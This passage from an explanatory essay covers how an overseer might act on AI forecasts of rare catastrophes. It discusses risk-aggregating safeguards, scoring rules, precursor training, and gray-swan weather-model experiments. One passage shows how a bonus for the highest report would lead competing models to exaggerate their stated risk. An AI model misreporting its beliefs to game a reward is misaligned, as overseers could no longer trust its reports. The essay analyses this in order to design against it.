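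Suppose a theory with a 0.1% risk has a posterior probability of 90% and a theory with a 2% risk has the other 10%. The weighted average risk is 0.29%, but with any α up to 10%, the overseer acts on 2%. If the true theory's prior probability was 10% and the overseer wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.5%. A theory with a posterior probability of 1% could then determine the risk the overseer acts on, even if its risk estimate is 60%.

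Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions, any of which could cause an explosion if its reward was too high. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rejected few actions when α was close to one, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a safeguard based on the average risk, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. There were 1,024 candidate theories, so a 95% guarantee would have required an α below 0.005%, which would have made the safeguard far too cautious. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems.

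The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of forecasters. If each of ten forecasters independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a question, at least one will do so on 40% of questions. With 50 forecasters, the figure is 92%. Judging forecasters by past performance removes wild alarmists quickly but moderate ones slowly. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% and a rival theory starts with the same probability as the correct one. If the rival theory puts the risk at 50%, seven questions without a catastrophe reduce its posterior probability below 1%. If it puts the risk at 2%, this takes about 240 questions.

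Whether models exaggerate depends on how the overseer rewards them. If the reward is a proper score on the highest report, the most worried model does best by reporting its belief. The others earn the same whatever they report below that figure, so they have no reason to do research. Adding a bonus for the highest report would encourage exaggeration. If two models both believe 2%, either can win the bonus by reporting 2.1%, which worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.000001. With a bonus of 0.01, competition between them could push reports as high as 12%. Scoring each raw report separately, with no bonus, lets the overseer act on the highest one without rewarding exaggeration.

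Acting on a warning can also distort the training data. If the overseer prevents the catastrophe, the recorded outcome is "no", and training on it penalizes the model for the warning. The overseer could instead ask what would happen if nobody acted, but once somebody acts, that outcome can't be observed.

The 2026 proposal for a disinterested predictor returns to averaging over theories. Its safeguard blocks an action if the predicted log-odds of harm exceed the log-odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set amount. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is larger in log-odds than a rise from 30% to 60%, so the safeguard responds to increases in small probabilities. But a minority theory affects the averaged prediction only in proportion to its posterior probability.

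### Practising on events that do resolve

Real catastrophes are too rare to train on, so developers may use related events instead. Suppose a payment system can collapse only after a large bank fails. A 2% risk of collapse might then be the product of a 20% chance that a large bank fails and a 10% chance that the system collapses if one does. Bank failures are common enough to give useful feedback.

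How much this helps depends on what the model and its peers disagree about. If the peers put the chance of a bank failure at 1%, knowing that it is 20% improves the expected Brier score by 0.036, a hundred times the gain from the original tail information. The advantage then shows after about 70 questions instead of 870. If the peers agree that the chance of a bank failure is 20% but put the chance of collapse after one at 0.5% instead of 10%, the advantage shows only after about 160 bank failures. Collecting those would take about 800 questions, hardly fewer than the original 870.

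A model must also apply what it learns from milder events to severe ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing all Category 3–5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then having it forecast 20 Category 5 storms. It predicted ordinary weather and weaker cyclones as accurately as the version trained on all the data, but it badly underestimated the strongest storms. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Removing a random quarter of the data instead did no harm, so the missing storms caused the problem, not the smaller dataset.

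The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model could partly forecast Category 5 storms in that region, so examples from another ocean were useful.

A real flood gave a similar result. In April 2024, Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the highest figure for the area in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than the area's maximum in the training data. The researchers attribute the successes to comparable or stronger storms of the same kind elsewhere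 in the training data, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment because the researchers did not retrain the models from scratch without those storms, which would have been too expensive.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than worldwide. But the study didn't remove strong storms from the training data, so it doesn't show that the models can forecast a kind of extreme absent from that data.

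These results suggest that training on precursors works best when the catastrophe would develop like events in the training data, and when some of those events were just as severe. A model might learn about a national bank run from a local one, but it may learn little from many small outbreaks about a pandemic that spreads by a different route. The experiments used weather models, whereas language models might be able to use written theory to reason about an unprecedented event. No comparable experiment appears to have removed severe events from a language model's training questions.

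Simulation can supply the missing severe cases. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of 2022's Hurricane Fiona that would send it into the US East Coast instead of north over the Atlantic. The simulated storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. They got similar results with four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data, though they didn't train a forecaster on them.

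Simulated catastrophes can teach a model to recognize warning signs, but they can't teach it how common real catastrophes are. If half the simulated cases end in catastrophe and the true rate is 2%, the overseer has to divide the model's odds by 49, which turns a report of 80% into 7.5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same report becomes 0.4%. The correction therefore depends on the true rate, for which the model and its peers give different estimates.

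Questions generated from news articles have a related bias, because news covers what happened more than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model on one such dataset without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so it must have relied on patterns in how the questions were written. Long-range questions can also bias a dataset. If a developer trains in 2026 on every question that has already resolved, "Will this country have a civil war before 2036?" can appear only if the answer is yes. The dataset should include only questions that could already have resolved either way.

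Training on rare outcomes also requires unusually accurate labels. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an automated search system determined the outcomes of generated questions. If 1% of events are labelled as non-events and 1% of non-events as events, the best-scoring forecasts for risks of 0.1% and 2% become 1.1% and 3.0%, so a twentyfold difference shrinks to less than threefold. At a 5% error rate, they become 5.1% and 6.8%. Peer prediction doesn't use outcome labels, but it rewards a warning only if some peers might find the same evidence.
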